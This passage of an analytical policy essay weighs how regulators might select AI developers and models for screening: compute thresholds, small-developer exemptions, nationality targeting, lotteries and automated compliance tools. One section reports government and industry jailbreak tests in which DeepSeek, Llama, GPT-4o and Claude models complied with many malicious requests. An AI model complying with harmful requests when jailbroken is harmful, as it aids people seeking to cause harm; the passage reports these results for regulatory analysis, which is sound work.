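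Publishers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are unusually easy to screen. Outsiders can test these models without permission and often calculate their training compute, as they can for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not for most closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A regulator that looked wherever evidence was easiest to find would examine open developers more often, which would punish them for their openness. A better reason to test open-weight models thoroughly before release is that developers cannot recall downloaded copies.

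Companies that modify someone else's model may not know how much compute the original took, which they need for the EU's one-third test. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they then use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. But they still have to find out whether the original model presents systemic risk.

Foreign developers may have to comply with several sets of rules and hire local representatives. The AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The cloud rules proposed by the US Commerce Department would also affect customers in allied countries. According to a 2024 Lawfare article, they could raise concerns abroad about privacy, reliance on large US technology companies and the reach of US law.

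### Exempting small developers

The case for exemptions is strongest when the checks are expensive. Transformer argues that capability evaluations for every new model would be too costly for many start-ups and would waste thousands of tests on models very unlikely to be dangerous. A compute threshold that rises over time would limit the evaluations to a few rich companies. The argument is weaker for declarations, since a start-up can multiply its model's parameter count by the number of training tokens in minutes.

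An exemption can also have a separate aim, such as encouraging new companies to compete. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts that a limit on staff or revenue may suit that purpose, but calls generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable" for AI at present, because of small but influential developers such as DeepSeek. A revenue limit could exempt a well-funded new laboratory that has nothing on sale yet.

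California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would initially have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Falling chip prices would have let developers train larger models each year without being covered. In 2024, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a developer could have used 1.4 × 10^26 before reaching the cost limit. If computing prices fell by a factor of 1.35 a year, $100 million would buy 3.5 × 10^26 operations three years later. The bill would also have raised the limit with inflation, which would have exempted still larger models.

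O'Keefe and Frazier mention a newer proposal to base coverage on a company's total spending on AI research or computing power. This would include a rich laboratory with few employees and no revenue, and leave out a large retailer that is only trying out AI. Like any exemption for small developers, it would still miss a dangerous model that was cheap to build.

A regulator can avoid some of this conflict by varying the duties instead of exempting small developers from all of them. Even a tiny developer can report its compute. The regulator could then require an evaluation only if the model appears risky, and pay part of the cost if the developer is small. This keeps small developers visible to the regulator at little expense to them, but the subsidy needs funding.

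### Targeting by nationality

The Commerce proposal would have checked a foreign student renting one chip, but an American company with 10,000 chips would only have had to show that it was American. The proposal treated them differently because the department relied on emergency powers that Congress intended for threats from abroad, and it did not need evidence that foreign customers were more likely to train dangerous models.

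Egan and Heim also use nationality, but only for customers above their compute threshold. Their possible reasons for reporting a customer to the government include a director's current affiliation with a research institute in a "country of concern", or large data transfers to or from such a country. They worry that the Chinese military could rent chips that US export controls prevent it from buying. The government needs to know customers' nationality to enforce those controls, but nationality is a much weaker sign that a model exceeds a compute or capability threshold. A harmless company could attract suspicion because one director works at a Chinese university.

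Governments also select models by origin. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, after a White House plan had directed it to study Chinese models. With a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI could show this difference only because it had tested American models too.

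Other tests found serious weaknesses in American models. In January 2025, the US company Cisco tried to jailbreak several models with 50 harmful requests. DeepSeek's original R1 complied with all of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with 96%, OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86% and OpenAI's o1-preview with 26%. A regulator that tested only Chinese models would have missed Llama, which failed almost as often as R1. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor also used publicly known jailbreaks to get around the built-in safeguards of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases.

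These models are now old, and the tests measured safeguards rather than capability, so the results cannot show which country's current models are more dangerous. But they show the risk of selecting by nationality alone. A regulator that tests only foreign models will find faults only in foreign models, and may take this as proof that it chose well. It could avoid this mistake by running the same tests on domestic models with similar capabilities and publishing all the results. Nationality could still justify extra tests for a specific concern, such as state censorship or hidden access for a foreign government.

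### Is random selection fairer?

A lottery prevents officials from favouring a national champion or repeatedly inspecting a company they dislike. Being chosen implies nothing about a developer's conduct, so an inspection should do less harm to its reputation. A properly run lottery also gives every group the same chance of selection. A formula can select one group more often even if it ignores the protected characteristic, as the IRS's choice of audits did with Black taxpayers.

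Giving every developer the same chance of inspection can still burden small companies far more than large ones. If an inspection takes €200,000 of a developer's staff time and the authority inspects one developer in six, the expected cost to each is about €33,000. That is 3.3% of annual revenue for a company that earns €1 million and almost nothing for one that earns €10 billion. If the authority selects the small company, the inspection costs it a fifth of its annual revenue.

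Fairness also depends on whether the lottery draws developers or models. If each model has a 10% chance of selection, a developer that releases ten models has a 65% chance of at least one inspection, compared with 10% for a developer that releases one. This may be reasonable if each model adds risk, but it is harder to defend if the ten are slight variations of one model.

An authority could reduce these differences by shortening inspections for small developers, limiting how often it inspects anyone it has cleared, or paying innocent developers for their time. With 200 developers and 34 inspections a year, full compensation would cost at most €6.8 million. The authority would also have to account for a cost that it could otherwise leave to developers.

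A lottery may be fairer to developers, but other people bear the harm when it misses a dangerous model. In the invented case, choosing the 114 tests by lottery instead of by targeting would leave about 12 more dangerous models undetected. A lottery is therefore easier to justify for a small sample of unflagged models, or for choosing among developers that look equally suspicious, than for an authority's whole programme.

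### Could AI make compliance cheaper?

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI systems will increasingly be able to do compliance work, such as running safety tests, preparing reports and tracking changes in the law. That would help small developers most, because they have fewer staff. It could also protect privacy. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a regulator's AI system could answer a company's confidential questions without a human official reading them, unless a later dispute made them relevant.

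One proposal, an "automatability trigger", would delay a rule until AI tools could make compliance cheap. In the proposal's example, a law restricts the export of models that could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The law takes effect only after the government finds an automated test that all covered companies can buy for no more than $10,000 per model. The test's false-positive and false-negative rates must each be at most 1%.

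In the invented population of 1,000 models, such a test would find 19.8 of the 20 targets and wrongly flag 9.8 harmless models. About 67% of its flags would be right, compared with 27% for the original test, and testing every model would cost at most $10 million. Tests this cheap and accurate would leave much less reason to exempt small developers.

Proving that a test is this accurate is difficult. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the government would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous, and the test would have to catch them all. There may not be that many, and variants of a few models would not count as independent cases. Requiring this proof might keep the law from ever taking effect, but with weaker evidence the government could not be sure the test was as accurate as promised.

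O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous capabilities may arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap, in which case the trigger would delay the law for too long. Some duties would remain expensive because AI software can't guard a data centre, replace tests that need human participants, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait before release. If only a few companies sell the approved tools, they may charge high prices. Someone could also use an automated pathogen test to train a model to be better at making pathogens.

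O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that regulators might inspect companies less often if the companies properly use approved compliance tools. Targeted screening would then treat the use of a tool as a sign of low risk, which would reward companies that can adopt one early. A fault in a popular tool could also affect many companies at once, while the regulator was inspecting them less often. O'Keefe and Frazier would not reduce inspections for companies that give a tool misleading information, but the regulator would still need to inspect some of the tool's users to identify those companies.
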